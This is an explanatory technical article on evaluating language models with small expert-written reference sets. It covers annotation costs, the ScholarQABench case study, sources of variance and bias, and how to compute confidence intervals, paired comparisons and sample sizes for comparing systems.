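# Small expert-written reference sets for evaluating language models: sample size, annotator expertise and reporting uncertainty

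## What an expert-written reference set is and what its score estimates

An expert-written reference set is a collection of test questions for language models, together with answers or marking criteria that specialists wrote in advance. Evaluators use these sets where only someone trained in the field can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, as with legal advice, clinical notes or reviews of scientific literature. Many sets are small, often 50 to 500 questions, but readers take the score as a measure of something much broader, such as how well a model handles medical questions in general.

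That step is open to doubt for two reasons. Different questions might have produced a different score, and equally competent specialists with different training and tastes might have written different answers to the same questions.

Writers are the people who compose the questions, answers or criteria. Graders are the people who score or rank the models' outputs, though evaluators often use another language model, an "LLM judge", instead.

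### Three uses of expert writing

In the simplest use, the expert's answer is a key, and a grader or a program checks whether the model's answer agrees with it. Keys suit questions with one short correct answer. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which material has a certain band gap and dislocation density, where the only correct answer is gallium nitride. A key is of little help in grading a three-page report, because two good reports may share hardly a sentence.

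For long answers, writers more often produce a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to one particular question should meet. Sharma and colleagues built a set of 101 requests for a research report, each with 20 to 43 criteria. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, and negative weights subtract points for errors and digressions. Weights of 4 or 5 mark what an acceptable answer must contain, and weights of −4 or −5 mark what it must avoid. Smaller weights mark what is only desirable or undesirable. An LLM judge checks the answer against the criteria, and the weighted results make up the score. *ProfBench* (2025) is similar, with 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, consulting and finance, and about 31 criteria per task.

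The expert's answer can also be compared directly with the model's. A grader sees both without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. *GDPval* (2025), a set of tasks from paid occupations, uses this method, and its score is the share of comparisons that the model wins. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does the same with an LLM judge instead of human graders, and counts ties in the model's favour. In a check with three judge models, each pair gave the same verdict on only 72 to 77% of comparisons.

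An answer that does well in one of these uses may do poorly in another. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system that generates rubrics automatically, reports that the human-written answers in the medical set HealthBench did not score highly under HealthBench's own expert-written rubrics. Perhaps a rubric includes everything experts could want in an answer, while a single expert's answer leaves much of it out. A 60% rubric score and a 60% win rate against experts are different quantities, and a model could plausibly beat the expert while missing a good part of the rubric.

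### Why the sets are small

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, names cost as the fundamental limitation of having experts write criteria. Large sets exist, but they take an unusual effort. For example, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria that HealthBench applies to 5,000 medical conversations.

The expert time and cost per question vary widely with what the expert has to do. The 20 clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, or just under 18 minutes and about $29.50 per rubric. The same team generated rubrics with a language model for two cents each. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal set, used three experts in turn on each of its 872 questions and cost about $154,000, or about $177 a question. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human labour for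 their 101 prompts, roughly 28 hours per prompt. In GDPval, the expert must do the whole job to supply an answer to compare with the model's. The tasks in its core subset take a professional 9.5 hours on average, with a median of five, and have an average value of $398.

Taking more care over each question also reduces the number of questions a budget can cover. At the same rates, the LexRubric budget would have covered about 2,600 questions if one expert had worked on each and nobody had reviewed them.

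### A real case: ScholarQABench

Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built the ScholarQABench benchmark to test OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions by searching 45 million open-access papers and writing a reply with citations. They describe the benchmark as containing 2,967 expert-written questions and 208 long expert answers across computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience.

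Most of those questions (2,759, in biomedicine and neuroscience) have no reference answer, because having experts write answers would have cost too much. The team could measure whether a reply's citations supported its statements on these questions, but not whether the reply was correct. The 208 "answers" are 100 rubrics in computer science and 108 answers that experts wrote out in full. The 108 full answers belong to a multi-field part of the set, which covers computer science, physics and biomedicine but not neuroscience as a separate field.

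Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at US institutions wrote the 108 answers. All had at least three years of research experience and several publications. They could use search engines but not language models. They timed themselves, averaging 56 minutes per answer overall and over an hour in physics, so the whole set took about 100 hours to write.

For each of the 100 computer science questions, experts searched the literature for about 40 minutes and listed the points that a correct answer needs. They revised the list after seeing answers from four AI systems. The lists average 4.4 points, and each "must-have" point counts twice as much as a "nice-to-have" one. The points make up 60% of the score, and general criteria such as length and citations make up the other 40%. For example, a question might have two must-have points and one nice-to-have point. An answer that fully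 covers the first two, misses the third and earns half marks on the general criteria gets four fifths of the 60% and half of the 40%, or 68% in total.

The headline result on correctness comes only from this part. According to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature* in February 2026, OpenScholar outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2, another literature-review system, by 5.5%. The abstract of the 2024 preprint had given 5% and 7%. The published figures equal the gaps in the preprint's own results on the computer science rubrics, where OpenScholar's small 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.1 against 45.0 and 45.6. The certainty of that lead therefore depends on a sample of 100 questions, not on the nearly 3,000 in the full benchmark.

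Sixteen scientists compared the models' answers with the 108 answers written by experts. Twelve of them had also written answers, but none graded answers to their own questions. One to three scientists graded each comparison. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without a search tool to the expert's in 32% of comparisons. They preferred the answer from OpenScholar's small model in 51% and the expert's in 37%, and the rest were ties. When OpenScholar ran on GPT-4o, they preferred its answer in 70%.

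The graders may simply have preferred longer answers. According to figures in Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the experts' answers in the published version average 424 words, compared with 706 and 1,447 for the two OpenScholar systems. To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o cut OpenScholar's answers to 50 questions to about 333 words. The graders preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the uncut answers. Length therefore does not seem to explain much of the advantage, although 50 questions are too few to settle the matter.

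Asai and colleagues write that so few written answers "may introduce statistical variance and potential biases" from the annotators' particular expertise. They add that the graders may have missed finer differences on questions outside their immediate areas, and that findings from 108 questions in three disciplines may not carry over to others. They also noticed that the writers of the computer science rubrics often asked for background and elaboration that the question did not strictly require. Language models are good at supplying background, so a system that answered directly could score lower than one that padded its answer.

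The systems in the study are now old. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024, and Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, pointed out in May 2026 that the comparison predates the frontier models of that time, which have since had successors. The computer science part of the benchmark has also evolved into a new version within a larger suite, AstaBench, as Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains. The win rates are little guide to current models, but the design is still typical of how evaluators use expert writing.

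### What the score estimates

In an invented example, twelve specialists each write ten questions with reference answers, 120 in all. Graders mark each system's answers right or wrong by comparing them with the reference answers. System A gets 84 right (70%) and system B gets 75 (62.5%), so A leads by nine questions, or 7.5 percentage points.

A buyer compares systems on those 120 questions to learn which would do better on the next thousand from the same line of work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions that could have been included. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across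 the wider universe of similar ones. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the selection of questions adds uncertainty. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

With an expert-written set, "right" in the example means "right according to the specialist who wrote the reference answer and the person who compared the model's answer with it". If the conclusion is to hold beyond those people, the target is an average over the questions in the population, the answers the model might give to each on different runs, the competent experts who might have written the reference answer, and the competent experts who might have graded. The observed 70% is the same average taken over the few questions, answers, writers and graders that the evaluators happened to get.

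Evaluators should choose which population of competent experts to draw from before they recruit. If a hospital wants a system to follow its own protocols, the system needs to agree with that hospital's doctors, and disagreement with doctors elsewhere is not an error. Published sets differ widely in what they mean by "expert". Asai and colleagues required publications in the relevant field, whereas Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or engineering and skill in designing tasks, not as a specialist in the topic of each prompt.

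### Variance and bias

If evaluators repeated the entire exercise many times, with new questions, writers, graders and model runs each time, the scores would vary. Their variance measures how widely they spread around their average, and their bias is the difference between that average and the target. The mean squared error of a score is its variance plus the square of its bias.

A larger sample reduces the variance of a score but not its bias. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a bias of 5. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then √(16 + 25), or about 6.4 points. Quadrupling everything the evaluators sample halves the standard deviation to 2 points, but the typical error falls only to √(4 + 25), or about 5.4 points, and further sampling cannot bring it below 5.

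Each ingredient of an evaluation can contribute to both kinds of error:

| Source | Variance, and what reduces it | Bias, which more of the same leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Luck in which questions came up; more questions | All the writers favour recent or difficult topics |
| Model's answers | A different answer on another run; more runs per question | Test settings differ from those in real use |
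| Writers | Luck in which specialists took part; more writers | All the writers come from one school or type of institution |
| Graders | One grader is strict, another lenient; more graders | Graders share a taste, for instance for long answers |
| LLM judge | One judge model is strict, another lenient; more judge models | Judge models share an error, for instance favouring whichever answer comes first |

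Adding questions reduces the variance that comes from the questions, but not the variance that comes from having only one judge or a handful of writers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured these sources of variance for LLM judges. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences between three judge models accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 17%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions. The largest source of variance therefore seems to depend heavily on how evaluators use the expert's writing, and adding questions is much better advice when that writing serves as an answer key than when a judge compares responses with it.

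*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, differences between questions are the largest source of variation in any single score. Averaging over many questions removes most of that variation, and at the study's default settings, differences in how lenient the judges are account for over 94% of what remains.

When an evaluation uses a single LLM judge, the judge's leniency could fit in either of the two columns. It affects every question alike, so it acts as a bias within that evaluation. But it is also one draw from the judges that the evaluators might have picked, and averaging over several judges would reduce the resulting error. Averaging would not remove errors that the judges share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists some known systematic errors, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer position. Agreement among judges cannot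 reveal a shared error, so Messing treats a judge's correctness as a separate question that requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

The same reasoning applies to the twelve invented writers. System A's lead of nine questions is smaller than the ten questions each writer supplied. If one writer's reference answers follow a school of thought that A's answers share but B's do not, that writer alone could account for a good part of the lead. Recruiting more writers from other schools would reduce this effect. If all twelve belong to that school, adding another dozen from the same department would make the score look more precise without reducing its bias.

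## Putting intervals on a score and on a difference

An interval around a score shows how much the score would probably vary if evaluators drew a fresh sample. The usual formulas treat only the questions as the sample, so the interval does not reflect the choice of writers and graders or any bias they share.

### The normal-theory interval

Miller recommends a standard error based on the central limit theorem. According to the theorem, the mean of many independent draws follows a roughly normal distribution, even if single draws do not. The standard error of a mean score s̄ over n questions is

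SE = √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)) / √n,

where sᵢ is the score on question i. If every score is either 0 or 1, this is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

System A in the invented example got 84 of 120 questions right. The standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3/120), or 4.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 61.8% to 78.2%.

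The formula works badly when there are few questions, especially if the score is close to 0 or 100%. A system that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly has a standard error of zero, so its interval is the single point 100%. Yet a system with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score on 12% of 20-question sets. At 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 85.4% to an impossible 104.6%. The interval for an imperfect score passes 100% whenever the share of wrong answers is below 1/(1 + n/3.84), which is 16% for 20 questions and 3.7% for 100.

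Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and 15 problems from a mathematics competition. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.) They also ran a simulation to measure how often the intervals are wrong. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this simulation of 80,000 evaluations five times with new random numbers.

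Since they knew the true accuracy behind each evaluation, they could count how often an interval contained it. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should have. Coverage was worse on the smaller sets.

### Three better intervals for right-or-wrong scores

Edwin Wilson's interval from 1927 uses the same normal approximation but applies it differently. If the true accuracy is θ, the observed score has a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The interval contains every θ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard deviations of the observed score p. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

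centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval's centre is slightly closer to 50% than the score is. The interval always stays between 0 and 100%, and it has a sensible width even when the score is perfect.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every accuracy that an exact binomial test at the 5% level would not reject. With S right answers out of n, its lower end is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(S, n − S + 1) and its upper end is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(S + 1, n − S), where Beta(a, b) is a distribution between 0 and 1 with shape parameters a and b. The interval's coverage is at least 95% for any number of questions and any true accuracy, but it is usually wider than necessary.

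A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each accuracy was before the test, and updates it with the results. If all accuracies were equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S). The range between its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles is a 95% Bayesian interval. Given the prior and the data, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary 95% interval this way.

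| Method | 84 of 120 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61.8% to 78.2% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 61.3% to 77.5% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 61.0% to 78.0% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 61.3% to 77.5% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Wilson's interval is a good default. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either that or the Beta posterior. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods on simulated sets of 15 to 100 questions and also chose Wilson's for right-or-wrong scores. The coverage of Wilson's interval stayed between 94.6% and 96% at every size, while the normal interval's coverage rose from 69% at 15 questions to 91% at 100. Many of Arawjo's simulated systems had accuracies near 0 or 100%, so the normal interval did worse than it would on a typical set.

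The Clopper-Pearson interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's on average in the same tests, with coverage of 97.6%. It suits cases where someone will rely on an endpoint of the interval and prefers too much caution to too little, such as a hospital that requires a minimum accuracy.

The Beta posterior is most useful when evaluators want a probability, such as the chance that accuracy exceeds 60%, or an interval for a quantity calculated from the accuracy. Its weakness is that the prior may not match reality. When Bowyer and colleagues generated accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% or 17% but kept the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, though the problem faded fairly quickly as they added questions.

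### How much the choice matters

Miller and Bowyer et al. both recommend error bars on every evaluation. Miller justifies the normal formula only for "a large number of questions", and Bowyer et al. accept it for sets with thousands. They disagree about smaller sets, which include most expert-written ones. Miller applies the formula to HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, whereas Bowyer et al. advise against it below a few hundred. They give no exact cut-off because it depends on the circumstances.

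The normal interval's coverage depends heavily on the score. The last column of this table gives that coverage, calculated directly for a system whose true accuracy equals the score in that row.

| Questions | Score | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Coverage of the normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 49.9% to 90.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 64% |
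| 100 | 70% | 61.0% to 79.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% | 88% |
| 500 | 70% | 66.0% to 74.0% | 65.8% to 73.9% | 95% |
| 500 | 95% | 93.1% to 96.9% | 92.7% to 96.6% | 93% |

With 20 questions, the normal interval is useless for a strong system. With 100, it is adequate for scores near the middle of the scale but still poor for scores near 0% or 100%. With 500, the two intervals differ by less than half a point, which could affect few decisions. Bowyer and colleagues describe a "fairly catastrophic failure", which seems right for very small sets but too strong for a system that scores 70% on 100 questions.

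Results from real systems are consistent with this. Arawjo drew small subsets from large public benchmarks and checked whether the intervals contained the score on the full benchmark. The normal interval contained it for 85% of subsets with 15 questions and 94.9% of subsets with 100.

Wilson's interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the normal interval for a right-or-wrong score. Miller's approach also covers rubric scores and differences between systems, to which Wilson's formula does not directly apply.

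### Rubric scores and other fractional scores

A rubric gives each answer a fractional score, such as 0.68, instead of marking it right or wrong. These scores usually vary less from question to question than zeros and ones with the same mean. Suppose a system averages 62% on 40 questions, and its question scores have a standard deviation of 18 points. The standard error is 18/√40, or 2.8 points. The formula for right-or-wrong scores would give 7.7 points. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models mistakenly used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores, which made some intervals too wide.

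On a small set, evaluators should also replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, because they have estimated the standard deviation from few scores. That value is 2.09 for 20 questions, 2.02 for 40 and 1.98 for 100. The system that scored 62% then has an interval of 56.2% to 67.8%.

The t interval works well unless scores cluster at one end of the scale. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage was about 95% for ratings from 1 to 5, even with 15 questions. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, which included some very lopsided distributions, coverage was 88% at 15 questions and 94% at 100. In the worst case it was 38%. Arawjo recommends calculating the t interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Coverage for this version never fell below 90% for single scores. To use it with a rubric that has negative weights, evaluators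 would first have to rescale scores using the rubric's lowest and highest possible totals.

Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead. They draw n questions at random, with replacement, from their set of n, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the mean, repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, but on a small set it has the same defect as the normal interval. If the system passes all 20 questions, it also passes every question in every resample, so the interval again has zero width.

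*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a paper on large-scale evaluation software, recommends the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap and says it has better coverage than the simple bootstrap. On small sets the correction seems to help little. Arawjo found average coverage of 82% for both methods on right-or-wrong scores, and 92% against 91% on continuous ones, and advises against bootstrap intervals for sets of fewer than 100 questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean, since the formula gives the standard error directly.

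Some metrics, such as the F1 score, are not means. F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. To calculate an interval for F1, Bowyer and colleagues count true and false positives and negatives, add one to each count, and use the four totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several categories. They draw 2,000 sets of probabilities from it, calculate F1 for each, and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In their tests, this interval had close to the right coverage, while the bootstrap interval's coverage was too low.

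### Asking the model the same question again

If the model answers each question K times and evaluators average the K scores, Miller's decomposition gives

variance of the mean score = (variance between questions + run-to-run variance/K) / n.

Extra runs on the same questions reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance, while extra questions also reduce the part that comes from differences between questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. Using two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

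Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts on real evaluations. A system's chance of answering correctly tended to vary across questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the system's overall accuracy. If that holds, exactly half of the variance of a single score comes from differences between questions. For system A, unlimited repetition would then narrow the normal interval from ±8.2 points to ±5.8, the same gain as doubling the set to 240 questions. Repetition is much cheaper, since another 120 questions would cost over $21,000 at LexRubric's cost of about $177 per question. But once the run-to-run variance is small, only more questions can make the estimate more precise.

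A common mistake is to treat repeated answers as separate questions. With ten answers to each of the 120 questions, someone might put n = 1,200 into the formula and get an interval of ±2.6 points, when the correct figure under Wang's model is ±6.1. Averaging the ten scores for each question first, then applying the formula to the 120 averages, avoids this mistake.

The error can be larger still. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, compared intervals that treat repeated trials as independent with intervals from resampling whole groups of related trials. The resampled intervals were wider by a median factor of 4.1 for single models and by a factor of 7.6 for all the models combined.

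An interval calculated from a single question, however precise, doesn't measure how a model would perform on other questions. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports how often models showed certain behaviours in 30 runs of a single scenario. When a behaviour appeared in all 30 runs, the Wilson interval was 88.6% to 100%. The paper warns against using such intervals to draw conclusions about the models across scenarios.

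Wang criticises evaluators who run the whole test several times and publish only the spread between runs as the error bar. That spread is appropriate if only those exact questions matter, as with a list of important unsolved problems. For almost any other purpose, it leaves out the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. Using overall scores is also an inefficient way to estimate run-to-run variance. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the one obtained by estimating the variance for each question and averaging.

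Miller advises against trying to stabilize scores by turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. Take a true/false test on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances run from one third to 1 instead, the average score also rises, from 67% to 75%. Evaluators should therefore test at the temperature users will have.

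### The difference between two systems

System B got 75 of the same 120 questions right, or 62.5%, which puts A ahead by 7.5 points. If the two systems had answered different questions, the variances of their scores would simply add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(4.18² + 4.42²) = 6.1 points.

The 95% interval would be 7.5 ± 11.9, or −4.4 to 19.4 points. This is the best calculation available to a reader who has only two published scores.

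But A and B answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. Miller recommends taking the difference in score on each question and applying the ordinary standard error formula to these differences. Equivalently,

SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two systems' question scores. Because r is usually positive, the paired comparison is more precise at no extra cost.

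Suppose that, out of 120 questions, both systems were right on 63, both were wrong on 24, only A was right on 21, and only B was right on 12. A's score minus B's is +1 on 21 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 87. The mean difference is 9/120, or 7.5 points. The variance is 33/120 − 0.075², or 0.269, which gives a standard error of √(0.269/120), or 4.7 points, and a 95% interval of −1.8 to 16.8 points. Because the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.39, an unpaired comparison would need nearly 200 questions for each system to be as precise.

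Since the interval includes zero, chance could explain A's lead. The 120 questions came from only twelve writers. Clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping, may widen the interval.

The interval on the difference depends on how many questions only one system got right, as well as on the two overall scores. If A alone had been right on 13 questions and B alone on 4, the scores would still be 70% and 62.5%, but the paired interval would be 0.9 to 14.1 points, which excludes zero. The intervals around the single scores would overlap as before. Checking whether two error bars overlap is therefore a poor way to compare systems that answered the same questions.

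McNemar's test uses only the discordant questions, those that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the systems are equally good, each discordant question is as likely to favour A as B. A got 21 of the 33 discordant questions right. A fair coin tossed 33 times would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, 16% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.16.

The exact test is conservative with so few discordant questions. A variant called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.12 here. In Arawjo's simulations, the mid-p version still had an average false-positive rate under 5% and detected 33% of true differences, compared with 28% for the exact test. For rubric scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size, though an ordinary paired t test did about equally well.

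### The Bayesian paired comparison

Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals for paired differences also have too little coverage on small sets. They propose a Bayesian method that works as follows for the 120 questions:

1. Draw 10,000 possible combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and a correlation between them. The accuracies can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The correlation is 2r − 1, where r comes from a Beta(4, 2) distribution, so positive correlations are more common.
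2. For each combination, calculate the probability of the four possible outcomes on a question: both right, only A right, only B right and both wrong. To do this, give each system a hidden normal variable on every question, with the chosen correlation between the two, and count the system as right when its variable is above zero.
3. Weight each combination by how well it predicts the actual results. Here the weight is P(both right)⁶³ × P(only A)²¹ × P(only B)¹² × P(both wrong)²⁴.
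4. Draw a new sample from the 10,000 combinations in proportion to their weights, and take the middle 95% of the differences between A's and B's accuracy.

For the example, this gives an interval of about −2 to 17 points and a probability of about 94% that A is the better system. This probability is compatible with the p-value of 0.16, though it may sound much stronger. The p-value counts uneven splits in both directions, so the comparable figure is half of the mid-p value of 0.12, or 0.06, which matches the 6% probability that B is better.

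Arawjo's later tests support a simpler method by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of questions, then uses the normal formula. For the example, it gives an interval of −2.0 to 16.8 points. Arawjo found that its coverage was at least 91% in every condition, compared with a minimum of 89% for the Bayesian method, but that it detected somewhat fewer true differences (20% against 24%).

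The Bayesian method also deteriorated beyond about 125 questions, probably because with more data, fewer of the 10,000 initial combinations fit the results well, and the interval depends on only a handful of them. Drawing more combinations should help.

All three paired intervals lead to the same conclusion about A and B, and their endpoints differ by only a few tenths of a point. Ignoring the pairing would have widened the interval by over five points. On a set of this size, keeping the question-by-question results seems to matter much more than the choice of formula.

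Pairing and repeated answers work especially well together. Wang calculates how large an observed gap on HumanEval's 164 questions must be to reach the 5% significance level. For two systems with accuracies near 50%, it is 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Averaging over many answers as well brings it down to between 2 and 4 points. (A gap that just reaches significance is still smaller than one that a test would detect reliably.)

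Wang also uses comparisons of over 100,000 pairs of models to derive a rule of thumb for published results. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For the invented systems, the rule gives 4.2 points, not far from the true 4.7. Wang's data all come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the rule may not hold for rubric scores.

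### Many systems at once

Five systems form ten pairs. If all five are equally good and evaluators test every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% if the tests were independent. In practice it is somewhat lower, because the tests share the same questions and systems, but still well above 5%. Evaluators should therefore correct for multiple comparisons if they pick out the most striking gap after seeing the results, but they don't need to if they chose a single comparison beforehand.

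Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Evaluators sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Every result before that point counts as significant.

Suppose a third system, C, takes the same test. The p-values are 0.004 for A against C, 0.021 for B against C and 0.16 for A against B. Their respective thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so A and B are both significantly better than C, but A is not significantly better than B. With the simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.0167, the difference between B and C would not have been significant.

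More elaborate methods make better use of the correlation between comparisons. Arawjo recommends the resampling-based Romano-Wolf procedure for sets of 30 or more questions, unless some system has fewer than five right or fewer than five wrong answers. But its advantage over Holm's method is small. On simulated right-or-wrong scores, Romano-Wolf separated the best system from all the others in 22.8% of cases, compared with 21.9% for Holm.

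Intervals also need to be wider to give 95% confidence that all of them contain their true values. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which sets the confidence level of each of the m intervals to 0.95 raised to the power 1/m. For three comparisons, that level is 98.3%, and the normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.39. The interval for A's lead over B then runs from −3.8 to 18.8 points.

A leaderboard with one error bar per system cannot show how noisy each difference is. Wang points out that the difference between two similar systems may have very little noise, while the difference between either one and a third system is much noisier. Intervals for ranks are more informative. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, after the correction. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly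 worse. In the example, A and B each have a rank between 1 and 2, and C is third.

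## How many questions a comparison needs

In the invented example, system A led system B by 7.5 points on 120 questions, but chance could explain the lead. Evaluators can calculate how many questions they would need to settle such a comparison before they pay experts to write any.

The number of questions a comparison needs depends on the desired power, the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. By convention, evaluators aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

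### Deriving the number

On each question, system A's score minus system B's is +1, −1 or 0. Let δ be the true difference in accuracy and d the share of discordant questions, which only one system gets right. The squared difference is 1 on a discordant question and 0 on any other, so its average is d. The variance of the per-question difference is therefore d − δ², and the standard error of the average difference over n questions is √((d − δ²)/n).

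An observed lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed leads scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

In the example, 33 of the 120 questions were discordant, so d is 0.275. Detecting a true difference of 10 points then takes about 210 questions, compared with about 860 for 5 points and about 5,400 for 2 points. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions. At LexRubric's cost of $177 a question, a set large enough to detect a 5-point difference would cost about $152,000, and one large enough to detect a 2-point difference would cost over $950,000.

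Evaluators should set δ to the smallest difference that would change their decision, rather than to the lead they have just observed. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) advise against calculating power from the outcome of a single experiment, because that outcome is noisy. If A's true lead were exactly 7.5 points, a new set would need about 380 questions to detect it.

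The value of d is harder to choose because it is unknown until both systems have been tested. The two accuracies limit its possible range. For systems at 70% and 62.5%, d cannot be below 7.5%, and it would be 45% if their errors were unrelated. Results on earlier questions of the same kind are the best guide. Card and colleagues compared all pairs of models on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, and found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on the validation and test questions. Without such data, evaluators can repeat the calculation for several values of d.

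### The smallest difference a set can detect

Often the number of questions is already fixed, and evaluators want to know what the set can detect. Solving the same equation for δ gives the minimum detectable difference:

δ = √(7.85 × d/(n + 7.85)).

| Questions | d = 15% | d = 27.5% | d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.3 points | 19.3 points | 23.3 points |
| 120 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
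| 500 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Two versions of the same model may disagree on only a few questions, which would put them in the first column. Systems built in very different ways are more likely to fall in the last column.

The first row is slightly optimistic because it relies on a normal approximation with only about 14 discordant questions. For a true difference of 19.3 points and d = 27.5%, exact calculation shows that the mid-p version of McNemar's test has a power of about 78% and the exact version about 71%. The top left entry is even less reliable, because a set of 50 questions with d = 15% has only seven or eight discordant questions on average, and nearly all of them would have to favour the same system.

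### Rubric scores

For fractional scores, evaluators replace d − δ² with σ², the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a question:

n = 7.85 × σ²/δ², and δ = 2.80 × σ/√n.

If σ is 20 points for the rubric scores, 200 questions are enough to detect a difference of 4.0 points, compared with 10.2 for the right-or-wrong scores in the example. But power depends on the ratio of δ to σ, and the systems' averages may also be closer together under the rubric, so the rubric is not necessarily more sensitive.

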